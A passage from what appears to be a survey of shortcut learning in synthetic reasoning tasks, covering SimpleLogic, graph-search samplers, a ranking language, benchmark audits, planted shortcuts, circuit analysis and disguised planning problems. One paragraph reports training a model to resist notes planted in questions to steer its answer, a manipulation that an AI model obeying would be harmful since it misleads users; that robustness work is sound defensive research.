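Without proof training, the pairs produced no gain, with an average change of −0.6 ± 7.8 points. On new problems from the training sampler, they lowered accuracy by 27.5 ± 14.6 points. The simplest model's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, little better than guessing. Vompa and Tammet suggest that such a model relies entirely on shortcuts and has nothing it can learn from once they are removed. Proof training raised accuracy on answer-first problems by 18.9 ± 8.4 points, more than the pairs did.

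Adding an edited copy of every problem also doubles the training data, which might explain part of the gain. Vompa and Tammet checked this by starting from half as many originals, so that the training sets with and without pairs were the same size. Over three runs, accuracy on answer-first problems up to depth 6 rose from 76.9% to 85.1%. With so few runs, their statistical test could not distinguish this gain of 8.2 ± 6.4 points from chance. At depths 7 to 12, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.9%. This gain of 7.4 ± 2.7 points varied less and was statistically significant.

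In the same comparison, accuracy changed by only 1.5 ± 3.1 points on problems from a variant of the answer-first sampler, and by 0.3 ± 1.3 points on rule-first problems. The models without pairs already scored 94.5% and 97.5% on these, so they had little room to improve.

Adding layers made a bigger difference. Models with both pairs and proof training, and with attention between all parts of the problem, scored 85.7% on answer-first problems with 8 layers, 96.6% with 16, 99.3% with 24 and 100% with 128. These results are a clear counterexample to Zhang and colleagues' claim that a model trained on one distribution fails "almost inevitably" on another. They don't show how much the pairs contributed in the larger models, since every model in this series had them. Proof training was evidently necessary, because without it models with 16 and 32 layers did no better than models with 8.

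The largest model's immediate answers were right 78.0% of the time on answer-first problems with up to 60 adjectives and depths of 7 to 12, both beyond its training range.

### Training on single steps

Enström and colleagues changed what the model has to produce. They fine-tuned BART, a pretrained text-generating model about the size of BERT, to output one rule that applies to the current facts. A separate program applies the rule, adds the conclusion to the facts and prompts the model for the next rule, until the model outputs "true" or "false". Total accuracy was above 99.8% for every combination of training and test sampler, including the balanced rule-first data.

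This setup makes the number of rules much less useful, since the count doesn't indicate which rule applies. But it also changes the task, because the program keeps track of the proof and the model never has to carry out several steps by itself. The model also has more training data, since splitting the proofs into steps produced almost 4 million examples.

Having the model write the whole proof at once didn't work nearly as well. When trained on rule-first problems, this version scored 63.4% on answer-first problems at depth 6. Another version, trained on answer-first problems, learned the link between depth and the answer. On rule-first problems at depth 6, it recognised only 3% of provable queries but still scored 76.5%, because most queries there are unprovable.

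The step-by-step model's rare errors revealed another cue, the ordinary meanings of the adjectives. It sometimes wrote "courageous" where the rule had "fearless", and it once treated a proof of "adorable" as a proof of "cute". The adjectives have no meaning in SimpleLogic, but BART had already learned their meanings from ordinary text. Enström and colleagues suggest training a model from scratch on a restricted vocabulary, or allowing it to generate only well-formed rules.

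### Three samplers for graph search

If every rule has a single condition, proving a query means finding a path through a graph. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used this simpler setting to study how the choice of sampler affects what a model learns. Each problem gives a start, a goal and a list of one-way links between numbered points. The links never form a loop. The model must name the next point on a path to the goal.

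They measure difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a model has to search before it can choose correctly. If *P* is the path from the start to the goal and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are the other paths from the start that share no further points with *P*, the lookahead is

*L* = min(|*P*|, maxᵢ |*S*ᵢ|),

where the bars denote length in steps. The minimum appears because a model can either follow the right path to the goal or rule out all the others. If the goal is five steps away and the only other path ends after two, the lookahead is 2.

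The *naive* sampler puts the points in a row, links each one to between one and four earlier points, and chooses a start and a goal at random. The lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. With 41 points, a lookahead above 6 almost never occurs.

The *star* sampler places the start at the centre of several chains of equal length and the goal at the end of one of them. It produces long searches, but every graph has the same simple shape.

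The *balanced* sampler first chooses the lookahead, with every value equally likely. It builds a chain of that length from the start to the goal, then adds other chains from the start that are equally long or one step longer. At this stage the start is the only point without an incoming link, and every other point has exactly one. To remove these cues, the sampler adds a chain that leads into the start and more points with varying numbers of incoming and outgoing links. It then renumbers all the points at random.

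Saparov and colleagues trained a separate six-layer transformer on 883 million examples from each sampler.

| Trained on | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Naive | Low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even ones such as 5 that occurred in training |
| Star | Reasonable accuracy on balanced problems, but lower on naive ones |
| Balanced | Almost perfect on problems from all three samplers |
| Balanced, lookaheads up to 12 only | Also succeeded at 13 and 14, but not beyond |

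The naive model failed partly because it saw too few long searches to learn from. Rarity doesn't explain why the star model failed on naive problems, since chains of every length were equally common in its training data. The variety of graph shapes evidently matters as well as the range of lookaheads. The balanced sampler improved both, so these comparisons cannot separate their effects.

The balanced model's success suggests that a transformer can learn to search when the training data make shortcuts useless. Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the algorithm this model had learned. They also found that models learned the task less reliably as the graphs grew, regardless of model size.

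### Keeping training problems within the model's reach

A model can also learn a shortcut because some training problems are too hard for it to solve in the intended way. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this using graphs with two-way links. The model must decide, for every pair of points in a graph, whether a path connects them.

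They first trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, in which each possible link was present with probability 8%. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, or two separate groups of ten points with every pair in a group linked, the models got almost no graph completely right.

The shortcut here is the number of links each point has. In a random graph, there is usually a path between two points with many links, but in the graphs with two separate groups, every point has many links and no path to half of the points.

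Two layers are enough for the correct method. A graph can be written as a table *A* with a 1 wherever two points are linked or are the same point. An entry of *A*ᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most *k* steps connects its two points. An attention layer can multiply three copies of its input together, so its output can cover paths three times as long as those its input covers. If the input to the first layer covers single links, *L* layers can cover paths of up to 3^*L* steps, which is nine steps for two layers. The longest path in a chain of ten points has nine steps, so the models could have solved those graphs.

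Ye and colleagues proved that 3^*L* is also the maximum *diameter* (the greatest distance between any two connected points) of the graphs that a simplified transformer with non-negative weights can handle. Training on graphs within this limit strengthens the correct method. If such a graph has separate parts, the shortcut wrongly connects them, so training weakens the shortcut. Training on a connected graph with a larger diameter strengthens the shortcut, because it gets the most distant pairs right and the correct method misses them.

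The remedy is to train on graphs within the limit. A standard two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with diameters up to nine generalised to the pairs of ten-point chains. The training data should also include graphs at the limit. With one layer, where the limit is three, models trained on diameters up to two failed on longer chains, while models trained on diameters up to four struggled even with short ones. A small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

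This approach leaves the correlation between links and connectivity in place but makes it unnecessary, because the correct method already gives the right answer to every training problem. That is not always enough. BERT has enough layers for every SimpleLogic problem, yet it still learned shortcuts from them. In Vompa and Tammet's work, the pairs removed the shortcuts, but the models without proof training failed to learn the target rule. A designer therefore has to ensure that the shortcut gives no advantage and check that the model can learn the target rule from the data.

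### Whether all the cues are gone

Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons why nobody could remove every cue from reasoning data: balancing many cues together takes too many resources, and nobody can list all the cues. Minimal pairs largely solve the first problem, since one edited copy of each problem balances every feature the pair shares.

The second objection still stands. The 50% argument covers only features that both members of a pair share, and the members must differ somewhere to have different answers. They may differ only in the target rule, as in the example about Alice, or the difference may include a trace of the editing. A designer can measure a list of possible traces but will miss any that are not on the list. Vompa and Tammet took such measurements and found that the number of rules concluding the query still had a correlation of 0.131 with the answer.

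If *m* possible problems are missing from the training data, there are 2^*m* ways to answer them, and all are consistent with the training answers. The training answers therefore cannot determine which one a model learns. The designer also needs out-of-distribution tests, and passing one rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed it. The BERT model trained on both of Zhang and colleagues' samplers passed tests on new problems from each, but failed on problems from a slightly different third sampler.

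## Testing a finished language for leftover shortcuts

A finished language needs several kinds of check. The quickest use only the program that generates the language, and the slowest examine the internals of a trained model. Running the quick checks first lets the designer fix most problems before doing much training.

### A language that ranks items

Suppose a designer wants to test whether a model can chain comparisons. Each text ranks five items by stating the four comparisons between neighbours, in shuffled order, and then asks which of two items ranks higher. One text might read: "Fep is above lug. Kiv is above dax. Lug is above wif. Dax is above fep. Which is higher, lug or dax?" The target rule is to link the comparisons. Here, dax is above fep and fep is above lug, so dax is above lug. The sampler asks about all 10 pairs equally often and names the two items in random order.

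A model can do well without linking sentences. Kiv must be at the top because it is the only item that no sentence places below another, and wif must be at the bottom because it is the only one that no sentence places above another. Seven of the 10 pairs include kiv or wif. A model that identifies these two items and guesses on the other three pairs gets 8.5 out of 10 right on average, or 85%. Two of those three pairs are neighbours, whose order the text states directly, so a model that also copies those answers scores 95% on average. Only the pair of ranks 2 and 4 requires chaining.

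Transformers do learn these rules. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to compare images whose ranking changed in every sequence. Each sequence gave the order of every neighbouring pair in a ranking of seven images, and the training questions covered only those pairs. The models learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. They did no better than chance on other pairs, unless the pair included the top or bottom image. When the training questions also covered distant pairs, models of the same kind learned to answer them.

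The designer can repair the language by removing the questions that these rules can answer. The new version has seven items, and its questions cover only the non-neighbouring pairs among ranks 2 to 6, which are 2–4, 2–5, 2–6, 3–5, 3–6 and 4–6. The comparisons never state the answer directly, and the top and bottom items never appear in a question. Every item in a question occurs exactly twice in the comparisons, once as the higher item and once as the lower, so a model cannot find the answer by counting how often each item appears in either position.

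One cue survives because the top item is still easy to recognise and one sentence places another item directly below it. That item has rank 2, so it is higher than any item the question can pair it with. Similarly, the item directly above the bottom one has rank 6, so it is always the lower of its pair. A model that recognises these two items can answer every pair except 3–5, and guessing on that pair gives an expected score of 5.5 out of 6, or 91.7%.

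Per-sequence renaming doesn't remove the cue, because the cue depends on where a name occurs and not on which name it is. If the sampler draws the seven names from a pool of 16, there are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 ways to assign them. That is far too many to memorise, but a model can use the cue without memorising them.

### Scoring cheap rules and partial inputs

The repaired language has about 498 billion possible texts, counting every choice of names, sentence order and order of the two items in the question. None of the shortcut rules depends on these choices, so a program can score each rule exactly by listing the six pairs. The table shows the scores for the original language, the repaired one, and a 15-item version that asks about non-neighbouring pairs among ranks 2 to 14. Each rule guesses when it doesn't apply.

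| Rule | 5 items | 7 items | 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a stated comparison | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Spot the top and bottom items | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Both of these | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Spot the top and bottom items and their neighbours | 100% | 91.7% | 65.9% |
| Find one item that lies between the two in the question | 65% | 75% | 58.3% |
| The last two rules together | 100% | 100% | 72.7% |

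The enumeration reveals two easily missed problems. In the original language, a model that recognises the neighbours of the ends can order ranks 2 and 4 without chaining comparisons. In the repaired language, a model never has to link more than two comparisons, because the neighbour cue leaves only ranks 3 and 5 unresolved, and these can be ordered through item 4.

A general-purpose learner can search for shortcuts more widely than a list of rules can, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They audit benchmarks of questions about images and videos by looking for answers that a model could get from the text alone. One of their tools is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and trains in seconds. They give it features such as the type of object in the question, train it on four fifths of the questions and score it on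 the rest, then repeat with a different fifth held out until they have scored every question. On VSI-Bench, which uses templated questions about videos of rooms, the forest estimated object size almost entirely from the typical size of each type of object. This works for objects such as dishwashers, which barely vary in size.

Such an audit can leak answers. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers to the held-out questions and checking that none of their feature values change. If one does, the feature was computed from the answer. Related questions can also leak information. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about the same room in the same fifth, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, so part of the higher score came from training on other questions about the same room. The equivalent in the ranking language is to keep all questions about one named ranking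 together.

A designer can also hide part of the input, as Niven and Kao did when they trained BERT without the claim or the reason. This test misses shortcuts that need more than one part. In the ranking language, a model given only the question has just two arbitrary names, and a model given only the comparisons has no indication of which items to compare, so both score 50%. A model given both parts can still score 91.7% by using the neighbour cue.

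*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) constructs an extreme case of this problem. It adds a code word to each sentence in SNLI's sentence pairs, which each have one of three labels. For example, A in the first sentence and B in the second meant one label, while A with D and A with F meant the other two. Every code word was equally compatible with all three labels, so a model that saw only one sentence could learn nothing about the label from its code word, but a model that saw both could read off the label.

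They also found the problem in the real SNLI data. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which should hardly matter, raised this to 74.6%. A low score on partial input therefore rules out shortcuts only in the part of the input that the model saw.

### Training a weak model

Fixed rules and hand-made features cannot catch every shortcut, so the next step is to train a model that takes whole texts as input but is too weak to learn the target rule. If it scores well, it is probably using a shortcut. For the ranking language, the designer might start with a model that sees only word counts, then try a one-layer transformer.

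Testing an existing model without the images can miss a difference between benchmarks that appears only after training. Brown and colleagues compared two benchmarks on which a language model without the images did about equally badly at first, scoring 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. After training on questions from each benchmark that were not used to test it, the model gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

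If a weak model fails to find shortcuts in a language, that is only weak evidence that the language has none. Feng and colleagues mention SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark whose designers used a group of simple classifiers to reject wrong answers that were too easy to spot. BERT, a much stronger model, then solved it easily. Brown and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds on what a better learner could exploit.

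A high score can also mislead, because the weak model may be more capable than the designer thinks. In the repaired ranking language, the longest chain needed has two links, which a small transformer could plausibly learn. Accuracy for each pair helps to show whether the model used a shortcut or linked comparisons. A model that relies on the neighbours of the ends will get five pairs right every time and 3–5 half the time, while a model that only links two comparisons will get 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6 right and guess on the others.

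### Testing on a second sampler

A second sampler can shift the balance between the cue and the target rule. If half its questions are about 3–5, instead of one in six, the neighbour cue's score falls from 91.7% to 75%. If all of them are, the score falls to 50%. Todd and colleagues' test sets for individual algebraic methods work on the same principle. In both versions of the sampler, the texts are as long as the training texts and use the same sentences, so a fall in accuracy is hard to attribute to anything else.

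Longer lists are a more demanding test, but failures on them are harder to interpret. With 15 items, the neighbour cue scores only 65.9%, but a model that chains correctly may also fail because its training data had no texts with 14 comparisons. The designer can avoid this by training on lists of many lengths and holding out certain combinations of length and rank.

In a test of longer chains, the two items being tested must also be far enough from both ends of the list. Suppose they are *d* ranks apart and the designer wants a model to take at least *d* steps, whether it moves from one item to the other or out to an end. The list then needs at least *d* items above the higher one and *d* below the lower one, for a total of at least 3*d* + 1. For two steps, the shortest list has seven items and the tested pair is 3–5. For four steps, it has 13 items and the pair is 5–9.

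A second sampler can miss any cue that it shares with the first. All the versions above state every comparison as "X is above Y", so none of them would expose a model that depends on that wording.

### When a cheap rule is a legitimate method

The neighbour cue is logically valid, unlike the number of rules in SimpleLogic, because the item directly below the top always outranks everything except the top. No choice of questions can make the cue misleading, and minimal pairs cannot remove it.

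Recognising the top and bottom items is also the first step of a method that works on any list. The model can set those items aside, find the new top and bottom, and continue inwards until it reaches one of the items in the question. A model that does this for as long as necessary has solved the task, even though it never links the two items in the question directly. It is reasonable to call a rule legitimate if it gives the right answer on every problem that the target rule covers, and a shortcut if it stops early or is sometimes wrong. By this standard, working inwards is a shortcut if the model stops after one step, but not if it can take any number of steps.

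Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) use almost the same language in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. Their texts rank nine items, and none of the questions are about the two ends. They trained transformers to write out a walk through the comparisons before answering. The walk starts at one of the two items in the question and moves to a neighbour, which may be the wrong direction. If it reaches the other item, the last comparison gives the answer. If it reaches an end of the list first, the other item must lie on the opposite side. From rank 2, a walk upwards reaches the top in one step, so the neighbour cue is the shortest case of a correct procedure.

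Russin and colleagues describe a second legitimate method, in which the model stores a rank for each item and compares the two ranks. This works only if the ranking stays the same throughout training. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports the same solution in small transformers trained only on neighbouring pairs from one fixed ranking. The transformers' internal representations of the items came to lie along a line.

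The two methods should produce different errors. If a model compares stored ranks, accuracy should rise with the distance between the items, because ranks that are far apart are easier to distinguish. If it walks from one item to the other, accuracy should fall with distance, because a longer walk gives more opportunities for mistakes. Russin and colleagues found both patterns in the same networks. Accuracy rose with distance for a ranking the networks had memorised and fell for new rankings given in the text.

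However, rising accuracy alone does not show that a model stores ranks. In a nine-item language like theirs, a model that recognises the items next to the two ends and otherwise guesses would score 70%, 75%, 83%, 100% and 100% on items two, three, four, five and six ranks apart. The falling accuracy on new rankings is therefore evidence against this cue as well as for the walk. In a related experiment, networks that had to answer immediately from a shuffled ranking were near chance at every distance above one, so they evidently copied stated comparisons but made little use of the neighbour cue.

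### Planting a known shortcut

When an audit finds no shortcuts, either the language has none or the audit isn't sensitive enough to detect them. A designer can find out which by planting a shortcut and rerunning the same checks.

To test the audit, the designer could make a copy of the ranking language in which the question names the higher item first 60% of the time. Always choosing the first item then scores 60%, and a working audit should find this. Copies with a weaker bias would show how small a shortcut the audit can detect. With 10,000 problems, the standard error of a 50% score is half a percentage point, so a cue that scores 51% is only two standard errors above chance, and anything weaker will usually go unnoticed. The five-item version can be a second test, since its simple rules and their scores are already known.

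Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a careful procedure for this. They wanted to test salience methods, which score how much each word contributed to a model's decision. They took collections of film reviews and online comments and added about 20% more examples containing special tokens that determined the label. They planted three types of shortcut:

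- a single token that gives the label
- a token that gives the label only if a second token is also present
- two tokens whose order gives the label

For the last two types, they also put single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a token alone did not predict it.

Before scoring any salience method, Bastings and colleagues checked that the models used the shortcut. They built a test set where only the planted tokens determined the label. Models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7% on it, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, which shows that nothing else in those texts predicts the label. The researchers could then count how often a salience method ranked the planted tokens highest. Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, and one method that others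 had considered too simple worked very well for BERT.

Results can also depend on where the shortcut is. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method that estimates how much a classifier relies on an image and how much on the accompanying text. The method flagged every shortcut planted in an image but only 73.8% of those planted in text. The test used only 10 or 15 inputs per group, so although the method raised no false alarms, occasional ones can't be ruled out.

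Planting distractions can create a new shortcut by accident. *Zuse* (2026) describes training a language model to ignore notes planted in a question to push it towards a particular option. After the first round of training, the model followed only 0.2% of the notes, down from 37.6%. But its accuracy was 81.7% on questions with notes, compared with 75.6% on questions without them. Every note in the training data had named a wrong option, so the model could use the notes to rule options out. When some notes named the correct option, this advantage disappeared. A designer should therefore be suspicious if a planted distraction improves a model's accuracy.

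A check that finds a planted shortcut may still miss one that nobody knows about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models that demonstrably relied on planted cues, then tested three kinds of explanation method, assuming that the user did not know the cue. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to cues that a model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that the explanations do contain significant information about unknown cues. Both findings can be true, because an explanation can contain information that a person cannot recognise.

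The same problem arises in the ranking language. If a salience method highlights the sentence "Kiv is above dax", a reader who doesn't know about the neighbour cue will probably conclude that the model is processing the comparisons correctly.

### Reconstructing a model's search algorithm

To learn which method a model uses, researchers can examine its internal computation. Saparov and colleagues did this for the transformers that they had trained to find paths through graphs. Their procedure relies on *attention weights*, the numbers that determine how much information each token takes from every other token in a given layer. For one problem at a time, it has five steps:

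1. Run the model normally and record its attention weights and its answer.
2. In the last layer, set each weight that feeds the final token to zero, one at a time, and measure how much the score of the model's answer drops. Then repeat this with each weight raised to the largest value in its row, because some tokens turned out to pass on information by receiving unusually little attention. Mark the weights that matter.
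3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and mark any weight that affects either the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
4. For each marked weight, find out what information it depends on. Replace one point's number with an unused number throughout the input, or erase the information about one token's position, and see whether the two tokens still match as strongly.
5. Starting from the first layer, join up the operations whose information comes from the input or from operations already explained. Discard any that do not lead to the answer.

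The result is a diagram of how information travelled from the input to the answer. In these diagrams, Saparov and colleagues found an algorithm they call path-merging. At the token for each point, the model stores a record of which other points are reachable from it. If the record for point 1 includes point 3, and the record for point 3 includes point 5, the next layer can merge them and add point 5 to the record for point 1. The model does this for all points at once, and each layer can at most double the size of a record.

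Researchers looked for a path-merging algorithm in trained models, using 2,000 problems that the models had not trained on. They counted a problem as explained only if an unbroken series of merges covered every point on the path from the start to the goal. Path-merging explained almost all the problems for the trained models. The same procedure did not find the algorithm in an untrained network, so it does not simply find path-merging everywhere.

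Near-perfect accuracy on three samplers is compatible with any method that works on all three, but the reconstruction identifies one that the model actually carries out. It may also help explain why the model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 but no more. The models often merged smaller records than they could have, since their training problems never required the largest possible merges.

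Saparov and colleagues sorted the operations into types that fit their hypothesis and discarded the rest, so their reconstruction could have missed a shortcut running alongside path-merging. They acknowledge that the models may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some problems. An untrained network is a useful control, but a model with a planted shortcut would be a stricter one. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a six-layer model that reads 128 tokens has 98,304 attention weights to test for each problem.

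In the ranking language, the pair 2–6 would be a good case to examine. A model that chains would reach the right answer by merging the comparisons that run through items 3, 4 and 5, while a model that uses the neighbour cue would reach it by relying on the sentences about the top and bottom items.

Disabling a suspected mechanism and seeing what breaks takes less work than fully reconstructing how the network reaches its answers, though it gives less detail. Russin and colleagues found the direction in their networks' internal activity that encoded the memorised ranks. Erasing it greatly reduced accuracy on the memorised ranking but left step-by-step answers largely intact. Disabling the two attention heads that read the relevant comparisons had the opposite effect. As controls, they erased random directions and disabled random heads. The results show that recalling memorised ranks and working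 step by step depend on different parts of the network.

### How circuits vary with the wording of a task

Many researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task with everything else disabled. They usually build one dataset and use it to extract one circuit. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests whether that circuit also explains other versions of the task.

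They measured how faithful a circuit *C* is to the full model *G* as

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

In one study, researchers wrote 32 versions of four tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling which object is in which box. The versions differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. For 136 pairs of versions across three models, the researchers extracted the model's circuit for each version and tested it on the other.

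| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each circuit also worked on the other version | 43 |
| Only one of the two circuits did | 86 |
| Neither did | 7 |

In one of the clearest examples, a circuit derived from questions about the first box in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

These numbers are less general than they look. The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, and several of its versions differ in which box the question is about, which changes the problem rather than its wording. All nine pairs from a task about completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions.

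Other studies reach different conclusions about how much wording matters by itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, used different circuits for different templates of the same task, and concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons changed the structure of the prompt along with its wording, for instance by reordering the names, and did not test whether the different circuits do the same job. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded only the instructions for three rating tasks. In one case, the circuits before and after rewording shared 74.9% of their connections, while circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than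 drawing new examples did. That study used larger models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, which may partly explain the difference. Changes in structure seem to matter more than changes in phrasing.

Another result from Rai and colleagues is more worrying for an audit. They extracted a single circuit from a dataset that mixed arithmetic problems and box problems. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, as good as the circuits extracted from each task alone. But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms, and an auditor could not have told this from its high scores.

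The same could happen with the ranking language. A model might use the neighbour cue for five of the pairs and chaining for pair 3–5, and a single circuit extracted from all six would look faithful on every pair. The designer should extract one circuit for pair 3–5 and another for the other five, then test each on the other's questions. The test is also worth repeating with "Y is below X" in place of "X is above Y".

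### What to report

To repeat an audit, other researchers need the generating program, its random seeds and a fixed version of the dataset. They also need to know what the program discards, since a filter can introduce a cue. For each check, a paper should report:

- **Cheap rules:** the exact definition of every rule and feature, its score and the chance level, including the rules that found nothing
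- **Weak models:** their size, training settings and number of runs, how the data were divided, and accuracy for each type of problem
- **Second samplers:** how they differ from the first, and the score that each known cue would get on them
- **Planted shortcuts:** their type and strength, the weakest one that the audit detected, and the number of false alarms on clean data
- **Inspection:** the thresholds, the controls, the wordings tested, and the share of problems that the proposed mechanism explains

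Russin and colleagues come close to this standard for their transformers. They published their code, trained 10 networks for each experiment, and tested every pair of ranks in both orders with 10 different contexts. They also report that one test gave worse results late in training for some networks, and they name the two analyses where they used a different test for this reason.

Repeated runs matter even when the settings are identical. Brown and colleagues' audit of VSI-Bench scored between 42.6 and 42.8 on every run, but on CV-Bench the gain from training ranged from about 13 to 18 points across reruns and divisions of the data. The scoring rule made a similar difference on CV-Bench. Many of the untrained model's answers did not begin with an option letter, and counting these as wrong instead of giving them credit for a random guess would have raised the reported gain from 13.1 to 18.4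 points. Brown and colleagues reported the smaller figure because the larger one would have counted learning the answer format as finding a shortcut.

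## Testing pretrained models with the familiar cues removed

An audit can find the cues in a synthetic language, but a model pretrained on natural language has also learned cues from text that no designer controlled. Researchers can test for these by changing only the words or the numbers in a problem the model solves. If the model was applying the target rule, its accuracy should stay the same. Several well-known tests work this way, and accuracy drops in most of them, but the cause of the drop is hard to determine.

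### True, false and fictional ontologies

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about *ontologies*, which here are small hierarchies of kinds and their properties. A program describes a hierarchy in simple sentences, assigns an individual to one of its kinds, and asks whether a statement about that individual is true. The solver needs only one type of inference. For example, if every cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore.

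The ontologies come in three versions. True ones use real words and real facts. False ones arrange real words at random, so a problem may state that all mammals are cats. Fictional ones use invented words. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) gives a fictional problem and a false one whose proofs have identical steps. In the fictional problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, so Max is bright. In the false one, carnivores are spicy, vertebrates are carnivores and Rex is a vertebrate, so Rex is spicy.

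Saparov and He tested versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, giving each model eight worked examples before every problem. Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It did much better on true ontologies than on the other two kinds, and its accuracy on them didn't fall when proofs grew from three steps to five. On five-step fictional problems whose sentences were in the reverse order of the proof, its accuracy fell to chance. The model was evidently using what it already knew to skip steps. It could still reason without that knowledge, since 93.2% of its steps in the five-step fictional problems were valid. Its mistakes usually began with a valid step that led away from the goal.

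The false ontologies are the most useful part of the design because they show that odd spelling can't be the main reason for the drop. They use ordinary English words, yet the model did slightly worse on them than on the invented words. The drop came instead from the loss of background knowledge that agreed with the answer.

The models may have had another advantage on the true ontologies, because there were only three of them. If the program picks each one equally often, the ontology in the test problem also appears among the eight worked examples 96% of the time. The scores are out of date because the models are from 2022, but few later tests separate the effect of unfamiliar words from that of unhelpful facts as well as this one.

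### Planning problems with disguised names

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but replaces the words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and one block "craves" another instead of being on top of it.

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models both versions of 300 four-block puzzles. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 18%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 40% to 2%. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, fell from 96% to 35%.

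Kharlapenko and colleagues then wrote 14 more sets of replacement words. QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set. That 42-point range is almost as large as the 49-point drop from the ordinary puzzle to the best set. The model did worst when the new words suggested a coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case, and better when they were unrelated to each other. When the new words were random strings, the model unexpectedly recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the names back, and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. They suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in its training data.

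Replacing names gradually shows more clearly how much the words matter. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and predicate names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of the problems, respectively. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop, from 67.5% to 40%, to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. But the additional failures were malformed actions as well as impossible ones, and any action name that didn't belong to the renamed problem counted as a failure. Some of the drop may therefore come from trouble writing unfamiliar names, similar to the trouble models had with variable numbers in COGS.

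The newest models lose much less performance. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, with hundreds of blocks in some tasks, and replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
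| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

For comparison, the best conventional planning program solved 234 tasks in each version. Small differences in the table mean little, since Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks when they were disguised (39) than when they were not (35).

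Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure alone, for example identifying a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. It did this consistently in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain why performance dropped so little, because the model solved seven fewer tasks in both groups, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. The disguise also led the model to write much longer reasoning, which the scores don't reflect, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

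### Respelled linguistics puzzles

A language puzzle shows words or sentences of an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar. This tests reasoning only if the solver doesn't already know the language. GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so it can answer a Welsh puzzle without working out the grammar.

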